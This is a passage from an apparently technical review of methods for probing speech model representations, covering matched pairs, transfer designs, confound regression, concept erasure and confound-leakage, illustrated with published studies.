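The two items in a matched pair differ only in the target property, as far as the researcher can arrange. In *Prosodic ABX*, Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) tested stress without training a probe. They used 15 English pairs, such as "permit" the noun and "permit" the verb, which have the same phonemes. Each trial uses recordings of both words by one speaker and a recording of one of them by another speaker. The model succeeds if its representation of the second speaker's recording is closer to that of the first speaker's recording of the same word than to that of the other word.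 At their best layers, all 17 speech models had error rates of 26% or less, compared with 29% for native listeners and 50% for guessing.

Comparing distances between vectors requires no trained probe, so nothing can learn an accidental regularity in the data. But the comparison detects only differences large enough to affect the overall distance, whereas a probe can find a small difference along one direction.

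He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, combined matched pairs with trained probes on a much larger scale. They used the speech synthesiser Kokoro to read out 116,300 pairs of sentences in one voice. Of these, 67,000 cover 67 grammatical tasks, with pairs such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". The other 49,300 cover four conceptual tasks, with pairs such as "A kettle is used for boiling" and "A hammer is used for boiling". For every layer of 16 models, they averaged the frames of each sentence and trained a logistic-regression probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

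| Type of model | Best accuracy | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM) | Above 90% on syntax, 80–90% on word forms, about 60% on concepts | Peaks in the middle or upper-middle layers, then drops sharply |
| Speech recognisers | Lower than self-supervised models | Holds or rises towards the last layers |
| Audio encoders of large language models | Higher than recognisers on syntax and word forms | Holds or rises towards the last layers |
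| EnCodec, an audio compressor | Chance | Flat |

He et al. conclude that speech models encode grammatical form much better than meaning, and that models can learn grammar from audio alone. They argue that a matched pair forces the probe to rely on the grammatical constraint because the two sentences share almost all their words. But the probe receives each sentence separately and learns from hundreds of others built on the same template. One of their pairs contrasts "Even Suzanne has really joked around" with "Even Suzanne has ever joked around". If the other pairs in that task also swap "really" for "ever", a probe can classify them all correctly by detecting the word "ever".

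The pairs were designed for another kind of test. *BLiMP* (2019), the source of the grammatical sentences, checks whether a text model gives the acceptable sentence of each pair a higher probability, which requires no training on the labels. Even on that test, simple rules can often pick the acceptable sentence. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that in BLiMP's agreement tasks, the subject is either right next to the verb or always the first noun.

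A trained probe can do well on some of these tasks from the words alone. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the same 67 tasks on text. Their comparison models included GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. A probe on the average of a sentence's GloVe vectors has no access to word order, yet its F1 score exceeded 0.9 on 26 of the tasks. They dropped those 26 from their detailed analysis of GPT-2. The speech study reports no such baseline for its own probes.

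A single word can give away the answer in many of the grammatical tasks. The conceptual tasks offer fewer such words; "hammer", for example, is wrong for boiling and right for driving nails. The gap of about 20 points could therefore come partly from the design of the tasks, which weakens the contrast between form and meaning. Untrained speech networks also scored above chance on syntax, as expected if the probes were picking up the sound of particular words. He and colleagues replaced the representations with random vectors as a further control, and accuracy fell to chance. But random vectors contain no information about the words either, so this control cannot show whether the probes relied on particular words.

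Crossing the words removes it. Take four sentences, "the cat sleeps", "the cats sleep", "the cat sleep" and "the cats sleeps", of which the first two are acceptable. Each form of each word now occurs once in either class. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a contribution $g$ from each word. Then

$$[g(\text{cat})+g(\text{sleeps})]+[g(\text{cats})+g(\text{sleep})] = [g(\text{cat})+g(\text{sleep})]+[g(\text{cats})+g(\text{sleeps})]$$

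The two acceptable sentences have the same total score as the two unacceptable ones, so no threshold on the score can separate the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones. A linear probe can succeed only if the network itself has combined the noun with the verb. The same design for the English stops would need the missing [sb] words.

### Similar sounds, different meaning or grammar

When the surface cue and the target property can't be fully crossed, a researcher can compare items that have only the cue with items that have only the target property. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) does this for word meaning, where the surface cue is similar sound. "Dog" and "dig" sound alike but are unrelated in meaning, while "dog" and "puppy" are related in meaning but sound different.

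They counted the phonemes that must change to turn one word into the other and divided by the number of phonemes in the longer word. "Dog" and "dig" differ in one phoneme of three, a distance of 0.33. They treated pairs with a distance of up to 0.4 as near-homophones; only 0.1% of random pairs are that close. Synonyms came from the dictionary database WordNet. They ran each word through the models without the rest of its sentence and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. Synonyms were more similar than random pairs, but near-homophones were more similar than synonyms at every layer of all six models.

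The result probably exaggerates the gap, since WordNet's synonyms are loose. One of its groups contains "learn", "study", "read" and "take", but a recording of "take" in isolation doesn't indicate the sense "take a course". Choi and colleagues also stress that information can be present in the vectors without dominating the distances between them. The finding is still a warning for anyone probing for meaning, because differences in sound move these vectors further than differences in meaning do, as the geometry described earlier predicts.

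They then looked at intent classification, where the performance of speech models had seemed to be evidence that they represent meaning. In Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of 30,000 spoken requests with 31 intents, frozen speech models score over 99%. Choi and colleagues replaced each request with counts of the individual words in it and trained a decision tree on the counts. The tree scored 100%, including on a version of the test with new speakers, so word identity is enough for a perfect score on those versions of Fluent Speech Commands. On this collection and a smaller one, Snips Smartlights, the word counts nearly always matched or beat the speech models. This comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because the tree was given the correct words, while a speech model has to recover them from audio.

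#### False friends of the English plural

Gauthier and colleagues used the same idea to test what a regular direction in the representations encodes. Subtracting the vector for "shirt" from the vector for "shirts" and adding the vector for "cheese" gives a vector near the one for "cheeses". The difference could encode the grammatical plural or just the added sound. "Beside" and "besides" differ by the same sound, but "besides" isn't a plural, so this pair helps distinguish the two explanations.

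For each such analogy, they ranked all 334,008 spoken words in their data by distance from the predicted vector and recorded the correct word's rank. They did this for layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0 and for a 32-dimensional linear projection of that layer, which they had trained to bring recordings of the same word together and push different words apart.

| Average rank of the correct word (lower is better) | Real plurals | Noun false friends | Real verb forms | Verb false friends |
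|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 8 | 6.7 | 76 | 37 | 66 |
| Trained projection | 1 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 8.7 |

False friends rank in the top hundred. If the direction represented only the plural, they should rank near 94,306, the rank given by random guessing. Most of what the direction encodes is therefore the sound pattern. The direction also carries over from plurals to verbs, as from "shirts" to "enters". In the projection, a noun-verb mismatch worsened the rank by 7.1 places on average, compared with 34.7 in wav2vec 2.0 itself.

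Gauthier and colleagues interpret the larger drop for false friends in wav2vec 2.0 as sensitivity to real inflection, but it may have another cause. The selection of false friends excluded all nouns and verbs, which leaves pairs such as "though" and "those". Speakers often say such words quickly and without stress, so their vectors may differ from the vectors for "shirts" for reasons unrelated to inflection.

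### Leaving the ambiguous consonant out of training

In a transfer design, the researcher trains the probe on one condition and tests it on another. For the English stops, the probe would learn to separate the aspirated p of "peak" from the b of "beak", and the researcher would then check how it classifies the p of "speak". Neither training consonant follows [s], so the probe cannot learn the rule "aspirated, or after [s]", which the confound class did not rule out. Martin and colleagues trained on all three types together, so their scores don't measure this kind of transfer.

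To see what the outcomes would mean, take the vector for the b of "beak" as the starting point. Let $d_Q$ be the shift that the phoneme /p/ makes, $d_A$ the shift that aspiration makes, and $d_S$ the shift that a preceding [s] makes. The p of "peak" is then at $d_Q + d_A$ and the p of "speak" at $d_Q + d_S$. A strongly penalised probe points along $w = d_Q + d_A$. Measure positions along that direction so that "beak" is at 0, "peak" at 1 and the boundary at 0.5. If the phoneme and aspiration shifts are at right angles, "speak" is at

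$$t = \frac{\lVert d_Q\rVert^2 + d_S\cdot w}{\lVert d_Q\rVert^2+\lVert d_A\rVert^2}$$

The table gives examples in which the [s] shift has length 6. The third column is the cosine of the angle between that shift and the probe's direction, where 0 means a right angle.

| Length of phoneme shift | Length of aspiration shift | Cosine of [s] shift | Position of "speak" | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | /p/ |
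| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | /b/ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | /b/ |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | /p/ |
| 2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.26 | /b/ |

If the [s] has no effect, a position near 1 means that the probe relies on something that "peak" and "speak" share and "beak" lacks. This could be the phoneme or the pitch after the stop. A position near 0 means that the probe relies on aspiration. The phoneme may still be represented in that case, because a longer aspiration shift can outweigh a real phoneme shift, as the third row shows. Training on weakly aspirated p's, such as the one in "police", against b's in similar words would shorten the aspiration shift and make a phoneme shift easier to detect. An intermediate position suggests a mixture, so reporting the position is more informative than reporting only the side.

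The last two rows show how [s] can disturb the result. In the fourth, the representation has no phoneme category, yet the probe groups "speak" with /p/. In the fifth, the phoneme shift is the longer one, yet the probe groups "speak" with /b/. Leaving [s] out of training prevents the probe from learning to use it, but [s] can still affect the probe's output.

It is uncertain how large the disturbance would be in practice. Choi and colleagues found short, nearly orthogonal vectors for the previous phone, which suggests a small effect. But each of those vectors represents one feature, and the [s] of "speak" differs from the silence before "peak" in many features at once. The combined shift could therefore be long, and a long shift can move an item across the boundary even if it is nearly parallel to the boundary.

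Researchers can estimate the effect of a preceding [s] from consonants that occur both with and without it. If the probe scores the l higher in "slip" than in "lip", the n higher in "snip" than in "nip", and the w higher in "swell" than in "well", the average difference estimates how much [s] raises the score. Researchers can then subtract this estimate from the score for the p in "speak". This assumes that [s] affects the score for a stop like p in the same way as the scores for l, n and w, which may be only roughly true.

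If there are enough such words, the p of "despair" and the b of "disband" make a better comparison. Any constant effect of [s] shifts both scores equally, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the probe trained on "peak" and "beak" still ranks the p's above the b's, [s] can't be the reason, although another remaining difference, such as voicing, could be.

### Transfer tests in published work

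Choi and colleagues' vector arithmetic tests transfer across places of articulation by taking the difference between [d] and [t] and applying it to [p]. HuBERT reached 94%, WavLM 92% and wav2vec 2.0 61%. On recordings from 95 other languages, WavLM reached 93%, HuBERT 45% and wav2vec 2.0 39%, and 68% of those analogies involved at least one phone that English lacks. Since the direction transfers this widely, it can't depend on the identity of one consonant.

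The voicing vector may still encode how a consonant sounds rather than which category it belongs to. Subtracting the vector from a [b] and turning the result back into audio lengthened the voice onset time, and larger amounts of the vector had larger effects. A probe that learned this direction from "peak" and "beak" would probably place "speak" near "beak".

*IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) applies the same principle to language models trained on written phonemes. Its probes learn a feature from all phonemes but one and classify the one left out, which prevents them from memorising which phonemes have the feature. The probe that separates vowels from consonants did best in all 11 languages tested. None of the probes learned the feature that separates stops like t from affricates like ch, which the paper links to the lack of timing in the models' input.

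To find out whether a dropped consonant leaves a trace, Mojarad and Tang trained a probe on the n of reduced words to predict whether the missing sound was t or d, then tested it on full pronunciations. They conclude that the reduced forms retain cues to the missing stop. Their probe had a hidden layer, so it wasn't linear, and they held out speakers but don't mention holding out words. A probe could identify "and" from the n and its context in both conditions, so changing the condition doesn't control for word identity, which stays the same.

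The linear probes in Kirby, Krehan and Gubian's *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) failed to transfer, and the reason is hard to determine. They were trained on two versions of wav2vec 2.0, one with self-supervised training only and one further trained to transcribe Mandarin, to distinguish Mandarin's low-falling tone 3 from its high-falling tone 4. After a syllable that ends on a high pitch, tone 3 starts higher and resembles tone 4, and listeners compensate for this. The training syllables came from whole utterances, and accuracy on new speakers rose from 82% in the convolutional layers to as much as 99% in higher layers.

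The test syllables moved from tone 4 to tone 3 in 14 steps and appeared either alone or after another syllable, about 192,000 items in total. When another syllable came first, the probes showed some of the adjustment that listeners make, most clearly in layer 8 of the transcription model. When the syllables appeared alone, the probes did not switch from one tone to the other as expected at any layer of either model, and those for the transcription model mostly classified the syllables as tone 4 regardless of pitch.

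So the 99% did not come from a tone category that the probe could find regardless of setting. Kirby and colleagues think the models probably rely on broad context. They also acknowledge that the probes were never trained on syllables without context, and that many speakers end an isolated tone 3 with a rise, which the test items lacked. Training a second probe on isolated syllables would help show whether the model makes the tone linearly readable without context. If that probe succeeded, the tone would be readable there too, but along a different direction.

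### What matching costs

Synthetic speech makes matched pairs easy to build, but it can introduce its own cues. Sun and colleagues repeated their stress and tone tests with synthetic voices and compared the results layer by layer with those for human speech. The typical correlation was 0.93 for both Japanese and Mandarin. For English stress, it was 0.85 with Kokoro and only 0.50 with Google's voices. Synthetic speech was therefore a good guide to the best layers in Japanese and Mandarin, but a less reliable one in English.

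In the study of 116,300 pairs, the synthesiser may read an odd sentence differently from a normal one. He and colleagues listened to samples for glitches and unintended corrections, but report no measurements of rhythm or pitch. Such measurements would help interpret one of their results. In the self-supervised models, the probes decode syntax best from frames 500 to 600 milliseconds before the critical word begins. He and colleagues suggest that the models anticipate the word from coarticulation, though half a second is a long time for coarticulation to span. The models also mix in later audio, which could explain the result without any anticipation. The synthesiser may also have changed its delivery before the critical word. Cutting each recording off just before that word and probing what remains would settle this, because in most pairs the words up to that point are identical.

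Matching also leaves a small and unusual sample. Most English nouns have plurals that can also be verbs, such as "stacks", and after excluding them Gauthier and colleagues had 753 nouns and 52 verbs. When they required five recordings of each word, only one regular noun, "hearts", qualified in the part of the corpus kept out of training. Their main results therefore come from recordings the model was trained on, although smaller analyses on new recordings agreed with them.

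Gauthier and colleagues also found 35 sets like "bay", "bays" and "base", and tested whether the plural direction leads from "bay" to "bays", which follows the English rule for adding an s, rather than to "base". For most sets, it always did. But the word that follows the rule ends in [z] in every set, and English has no sets to balance these, where that word ends in [s] and the other in [z]. The vowel of "bays" is also longer than that of "base". Gauthier and colleagues identified both problems and argued from their other results that neither explains the outcome. They could address the vowel difference only because phoneticians already knew about it.

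Matching does not control cues that nobody has thought of, and balancing one cue can strengthen another. In the example with 2,000 consonants, suppose one speaker, who sat far from the microphone, recorded only the 50 quiet b's, and another, who sat close, recorded only the 50 loud p's. In the full data, a probe that uses only speaker identity gets those 100 items right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 52.5%. Balancing for loudness keeps all 100 of those items and only 100 others, which raises the same probe's accuracy to 75%. Researchers therefore need to recompute cue-only baselines after matching, for every property of the recordings that they can measure.

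## Regressing the surface cue out of the representation

Regressing out the surface cue keeps every item in the dataset, whereas balancing can mean discarding most of them. The researcher predicts each activation from the cue, subtracts the prediction and trains the probe on what remains. Statisticians call this residualisation, and brain researchers, who use it often, call it confound regression.

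### Predict, subtract, probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the cues in a matrix $C$, with one row per item, a column of ones and a column for each cue. A cue with unordered values, such as the preceding sound, needs a column for every value but one.
2. Using the training items only, fit a linear regression that predicts each activation from the cues.
3. Apply those coefficients to the training and test items, and subtract the predicted activations from the real ones.
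4. Train the probe on the remainders of the training items and score it on the remainders of the test items.

With $H$ as the matrix of activations and $R$ as the remainders, or residuals, this is

$$\hat\beta = (C_{\text{train}}^\top C_{\text{train}})^{-1} C_{\text{train}}^\top H_{\text{train}}, \qquad R_{\text{train}} = H_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{train}}\hat\beta, \qquad R_{\text{test}} = H_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\hat\beta$$

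When the cue has only two values, the prediction for an item is the average activation of the training items with the same value. In the earlier recording-level example, $x_2$ encoded the level and nothing else, so it equals its prediction for every item and the residual is zero. The consonant feature $x_1$ averages 0.54 in loud recordings and −0.54 in quiet ones, because most of the loud recordings are b's. Regression subtracts those averages too. A linear probe then has these expected AUCs:

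| What the representation encodes | Before regression | After regression |
|---|---|---|
| Recording level only | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Consonant only | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.66 |

The first row shows the control working as intended. In the second row, the representation contains no separate information about the recording level, yet its score falls by 0.14 because regression removes everything that the cue and the label share. A drop after regression therefore doesn't measure how much the probe relied on the cue.

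This loss depends on the correlation $r$ between cue and label. If each takes two equally common values, regression leaves a fraction $1-r^2$ of the shift that the target causes in the representation. Here $r$ is 0.9, so 19% of the shift remains, and the difference between the class means of $x_1$ shrinks from 1.2 to 0.23.

### Keeping test items out of the regression

Regressing the cue out of the whole dataset before cross-validating the probe means that test items are used to fit the regression. Using test items before evaluation usually makes scores too high, but here it can push them below chance.

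Suppose the cue correlates so closely with the label that regressing it out over all the data leaves ten b's averaging exactly zero on some activation. If the eight b's in the training set happen to average +0.1, the two held-out b's must average −0.4. The probe learns that high values indicate b, but the test b's have low values. The same happens in reverse for the p's.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted sex from the brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size. Regressing brain size out of the scans over the whole dataset gave very low scores, some significantly below chance. Refitting the regression within each training fold removed the bias. They also tried discarding people until brain size and sex no longer correlated significantly, but this inflated the scores because it tended to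 discard the people who were hardest to classify.

In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) compared regression on the whole dataset with regression within folds, cross-validating on 377 people and then testing on another 54. Whole-dataset regression brought the cross-validated accuracy close to chance, while regression within folds gave estimates nearer to the performance on the new people. For speech, both the regression and the probe should be fitted without the test speakers.

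### Erasing directions

Linear erasure needs cue values only for the training items, whereas residualisation also needs them for every test item. Linear erasure uses the training values to find the directions that carry the cue, then removes those directions from all the vectors. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict the cue, removes the directions that the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe until the cue can no longer be predicted. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classifies INLP as predictive erasure, in contrast to methods that work from covariances.

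The best-known covariance method is least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It rests on the theorem that no linear predictor of the cue can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the cue. LEACE makes those averages equal in one step. Of all the linear maps (with an added constant) that do so, it changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For a cue with two values, it removes a single direction.

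The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the erasure. A logistic probe for the cue, fitted to its optimum on the same data, has an AUC of 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence that the erasure works on new recordings.

Like regression, linear erasure removes target information when the cue and target are correlated. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, when both are two-valued, erasure must either leave the cue readable within classes or destroy the linear signal for the target. Suppose that, within each consonant, loud and quiet items have the same average vector. The overall averages for loud and quiet items can then differ only because the loud items include more b's, and erasure can remove that difference only by giving b's and p's the same average too. In their tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the erased attribute remained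 detectable within classes in all four image models.

An alternative to LEACE equalises the averages within each class and leaves the overall averages alone. On chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

A researcher can do much the same with regression by predicting the activations from the cue and the label together, then subtracting only the cue's contribution. In the recording-level example, this removes $x_2$ completely and leaves $x_1$ untouched, so the consonant-only representation keeps its AUC of 0.80. This method requires labels only for the training items. But the regression then estimates the cue's effect by comparing loud and quiet items within a class, and only 5% of each class has the unusual level.

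### Emotion in five speech language models

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, used residualisation to study emotion in speech language models, which take in audio and answer in text. They gave five models acted English recordings from two corpora: 4,900 clips by 91 speakers from CREMA-D, and 10,073 clips by 10 speakers from VESUS. Each prompt asked whether the speaker was happy, sad, angry or neutral, and the model answered with a letter. Four versions of the prompt rotated which letter stood for each emotion.

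Over the ten combinations of model and corpus, the models' own answers were right 47% of the time on average. A linear probe on the activations that produced the answer letter scored 75% on speakers it hadn't been trained on. The relative gap was widest for Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, where the answers scored 28% and the probe 72%.

Part of the gap came from the model's bias toward some answer options regardless of the audio. Correcting for this bias, without emotion labels, raised accuracy in all ten cases, by 0.010 to 0.139. The rest came from how the model computes its answer. It scores each letter with a weighted sum of the final activations, so only a few directions can directly change which letter scores highest. A probe can use emotion information outside these directions even when that information doesn't improve the model's answers.

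To find such information, Peng and Nuchged chose a late layer of each model and picked the three directions outside the answer directions that best separated the emotions for half of the speakers. A probe using only the projections onto these three directions scored between 0.481 and 0.949 on the other speakers, where chance is about 0.25. It beat probes on three random directions in every case.

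#### Removing the acoustic descriptors

Actors tend to shout when they play anger. In CREMA-D, the angry clips are 13.7 decibels louder than the sad ones on average, and recording level alone separates these two emotions with an AUC of 0.98. In VESUS, the difference is 5.5 decibels and the AUC is 0.74. The probes could therefore have been detecting loudness.

Peng and Nuchged described each clip with ten acoustic measurements: its duration, the share of voiced frames, five statistics of pitch and three of loudness. A classifier given only these ten numbers scored 0.640 on CREMA-D and 0.343 on VESUS. They then regressed the measurements out of the three selected directions, using training speakers only, and trained a new probe on the residuals.

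A second, stronger version used twenty measurements, adding ones for the balance of high and low frequencies, the roughness of the voice and the shape of the pitch contour. A third version replaced linear regression with boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and so can also model curved relationships and interactions between measurements. In a separate test, every clip was set to the same loudness, the models were run again and the probes were rebuilt.

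| Model and corpus | No control | Equal loudness | 10 removed, linear | 20 removed, linear | 20 removed, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.752 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.655 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 0.823 | 0.802 | 0.610 | 0.574 | 0.494 |
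| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 0.668 | 0.655 | 0.413 | 0.385 | 0.347 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, VESUS | 0.690 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.610 | 0.568 |
| Qwen2-Audio, VESUS | 0.606 | 0.584 | 0.537 | 0.514 | 0.463 |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.488 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, VESUS | 0.561 | 0.544 | 0.493 | 0.453 | 0.410 |
| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.423 | 0.380 | 0.349 |

Linearly removing the ten acoustic measurements lowered accuracy by 0.039 to 0.255. The smallest drop, for Audio-Flamingo-3 on VESUS, was not statistically significant. After the strongest removal, accuracy was still 0.347 to 0.752, above chance in all ten cases. The measured acoustics therefore explain only part of the probes' success.

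The surface measurements explain more of the probe's score on some models than on others. On CREMA-D, the twenty measurements alone give a score of 0.664, about the same as the probe's 0.668 on Phi-4-MM, and removing them took away most of that probe's lead over chance. The probe on Qwen2-Audio still scored 0.752 after the removal, well above the 0.664 from the measurements alone.

Both the drop and the remainder are hard to interpret. Speakers also express anger through loudness and pitch, so regressing these out removes some real evidence of emotion along with any incidental features of the recording. What remains may be an abstract category of emotion, but Peng and Nuchged caution that it could also be acoustic cues they didn't measure.

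They also applied the removal to only three directions, which they had selected before removing anything. Other directions might contain more emotion information that the measurements can't predict. Boosted trees usually fit their training data more closely than new data, so the training residuals may have lost more of the emotion signal than the test residuals. That would make the probe worse for reasons unrelated to acoustic cues. Predicting each training speaker's activations from trees fitted to the other training speakers would avoid this.

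Equalising loudness and retraining the probes changed accuracy by at most 0.022. The original probes, applied to the equalised clips without retraining, lost at most 0.030. The second result is more informative because a retrained probe could have switched to another cue. The probes evidently didn't depend much on absolute level, even in CREMA-D, where it would have been an excellent cue. Some of the models may adjust the level of incoming audio. Equalisation doesn't change how loudness rises and falls within a clip, however, and loudness statistics were the measurements most closely associated with the selected directions in every case.

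#### Swapping activations between clips

A probe that passes these controls may still detect information that the model does not use. Peng and Nuchged tested this with pairs of clips in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. While the model processed the first clip, they replaced part of its activations with the corresponding part from the second clip, then let the model answer. Each swap covered four dimensions: the answer directions, the directions outside them that best separated the emotions, or random directions. They used 400 clips, with four prompts each, for each model and corpus.

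| Change relative to a random swap | Answer directions | Selected directions outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 0.018 to 0.363 more often | At most 0.021 more often |
| Answer changed to the second clip's emotion | Significantly more often in 8 of 10 cases | Significantly more often in 1 of 10 cases |

The models thus barely used the emotion information that the probe decoded from outside the answer directions. The later layers could respond to changes at that depth, since replacing all the activations there changed between 14% and 88% of the answers. The weak effect also wasn't due to small swaps. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, a swap outside the answer directions moved the activations more than twice as far as a swap in the answer directions, but changed about 2% of answers instead of 33%.

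The effect of a swap depends on the layer. In the same case, Peng and Nuchged repeated the experiment at eight of the model's 32 layers. At layer 20, both kinds of swap moved the answer to the second clip's emotion about 1.4 percentage points more often than a random swap did. By layer 31, the effect had risen to 50 points for the answer directions and fallen to 0.6 for the others. The swap at layer 20 raised the output score of the second clip's emotion, but seldom enough to make it the highest. Emotion information outside the answer directions may therefore have some influence in the middle of the network. It could also be spread over more than four directions, in which case these swaps would underestimate how much the model uses it.

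### Cues that survive the regression

Linear regression removes only the straight-line relationship between a cue and an activation. Suppose sad clips have a loudness level of −1, neutral clips 0 and angry clips +1, and all three are equally common. An activation that is 1 at the middle level and 0 at the other two has no linear correlation with level, so regression subtracts only its average. A probe can still use this activation to identify every neutral clip, even though it encodes only loudness. Adding the squared level as another column of $C$ would remove it, as would adding an indicator column for every level except one.

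Even a flexible regression leaves in any cue that nobody measured. In the emotion study, the second set of ten measurements lowered accuracy by a further 0.012 to 0.043, and the boosted trees lowered it by another 0.031 to 0.083. Since each extension of the control lowered accuracy, more measurements would probably have lowered it again.

Even when a cue is measured, regression removes only part of it if the measurement is noisy. Suppose half of the variance in the measured recording level is random error. The regression coefficient for $x_2$ is then half as large as it should be, and half of the difference between b and p in $x_2$ remains after subtraction. Including the label in the regression would leave 84% of the difference, because the true level varies so little within a class. Researchers who want to protect the target from over-removal therefore need a more accurate measurement of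 the cue.

### When the cue coincides with the label

If every b is loud and every p is quiet, regressing the activations on recording level predicts the average activations of each item's class. Subtracting this prediction gives both classes an average of zero, whether the representation encodes the consonant, the recording level or both. A linear probe trained on the residuals then performs at chance.

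To see why, let $y_i$ be 1 for a b and 0 for a p, let $q$ be the share of b's in the training set, and let $r_i$ be the residual vector of item $i$. A logistic probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives item $i$ the probability $\sigma(w\cdot r_i + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\sigma(w\cdot r_i+b)-y_i\big)\,r_i$$

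Set the weights to zero and choose $b$ so that $\sigma(b)=q$, which means guessing the overall share of b's for every item. With $\bar r$ as the overall mean and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ as the means of the b's and p's, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_w L = q\,\bar r - q\,\bar r_1 = q(1-q)\,(\bar r_0-\bar r_1)$$

because $\bar r = q\,\bar r_1 + (1-q)\,\bar r_0$. The two class means are equal after regression, so this gradient is zero. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $\sigma(b)-q$, which is zero as well. Since the logistic loss is convex, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and no other weights can do better. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this, as it too is smallest at zero. The fitted probe gives every item the same probability, so its AUC is 0.5 on any test set.

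The theorem behind *LEACE* extends this to any number of classes and any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each item with the mean of its class can't raise a linear predictor's average loss. If the class means are all the same, the predictor's output after this replacement is the same for every item, so its loss on the real items can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

A score at chance after regression is therefore uninformative when cue and label coincide, as they do in the aspiration experiment. Among the words "peak", "speak" and "beak", the label /p/ equals the sum of the two cues, aspiration and a preceding [s]. Regressing out both cues gives all three types of stop the same average representation, so a linear probe would fail even on a model with a perfect phoneme category.

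Real cues often come close to this situation. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) used several kinds of brain scan to predict grip strength and explained between 11% and 54% of its variance in new people. After they corrected for sex, the scans explained at most 7.5%. The scans also predicted sex with 68% to 93% accuracy, which fell to between 57% and 69% after correcting for strength. Correcting for either property removed much of the scans' ability to predict the other, so regression alone couldn't establish which of the two the scans reflected.

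### When removal adds information

Residualisation can also raise a score. Take a representation that contains only the consonant feature $x_1$, which is +1 or −1 and allows any probe an accuracy of 80%. Subtracting the averages for loud and quiet recordings turns its two values into four:

| Recording | $x_1$ = +1 | $x_1$ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.46 | −1.54 |
| Quiet | 1.54 | −0.46 |

Each of the four residual values occurs at only one recording level, so the regression has added exact information about the level to a representation that did not encode it separately. In ascending order, the values belong to loud, quiet, loud and quiet recordings. A linear probe on this one feature has a single threshold, so it can't separate loud from quiet recordings and its accuracy stays at 80%. A decision tree can apply several thresholds in turn, so it recovers the level and uses it to reach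 95%.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that this happens with real data. In their most extreme test, they used the label itself as the cue and regressed it out of ten benchmark datasets. Logistic regression then did worse, as expected, but random forests, which average many decision trees, and small neural networks with one hidden layer each improved on seven of the ten datasets. In one example, a small decision tree predicted whether bank customers would open a deposit account. Its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the regression, although the features barely changed (their median correlation with the originals was 0.99). The tree's predictions relied on tiny differences that the regression had introduced.

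Rounded or binary features leak as the table above shows. Continuous features can also leak if their distribution is skewed or has several peaks, because subtracting a group average can then create differences between the groups that a nonlinear classifier detects. In simulations with skewed features unrelated to the target, leakage grew with the number of features. It didn't appear with 100 normally distributed features.

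#### The ADHD case and the shuffling test

The clearest warning for speech research comes from Hamdan and colleagues, who trained a random forest to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features. They used recordings of 126 people, half of whom had ADHD, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.71. Depression is common among people with ADHD, so they regressed out a depression score along with age, sex and education, and the AUC rose to 0.86. When they regressed out only the depression score, it reached 0.91.

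An increase like this has two possible explanations. Regression may have cleared away variation that was hiding a real signal, or it may have leaked the depression score into the features. Hamdan and colleagues distinguish them with a shuffling test:

1. Shuffle each feature separately across people, leaving the cue and the label in place. The features now contain no information about either.
2. Train and score the classifier on the shuffled features, which should give chance performance.
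3. Regress the cue out of the shuffled features, then train and score the classifier again.

Any score above chance in the last step must come from the regression, since the features contain no hidden signal for it to reveal. With the depression score as the cue, the shuffled speech features reached an AUC of 0.84. Most of the apparent diagnostic power could therefore have come from depression scores that the regression had added to uninformative features. Fitting the regression only on the people without ADHD, a common variant in clinical work, didn't prevent the problem. The AUC on shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

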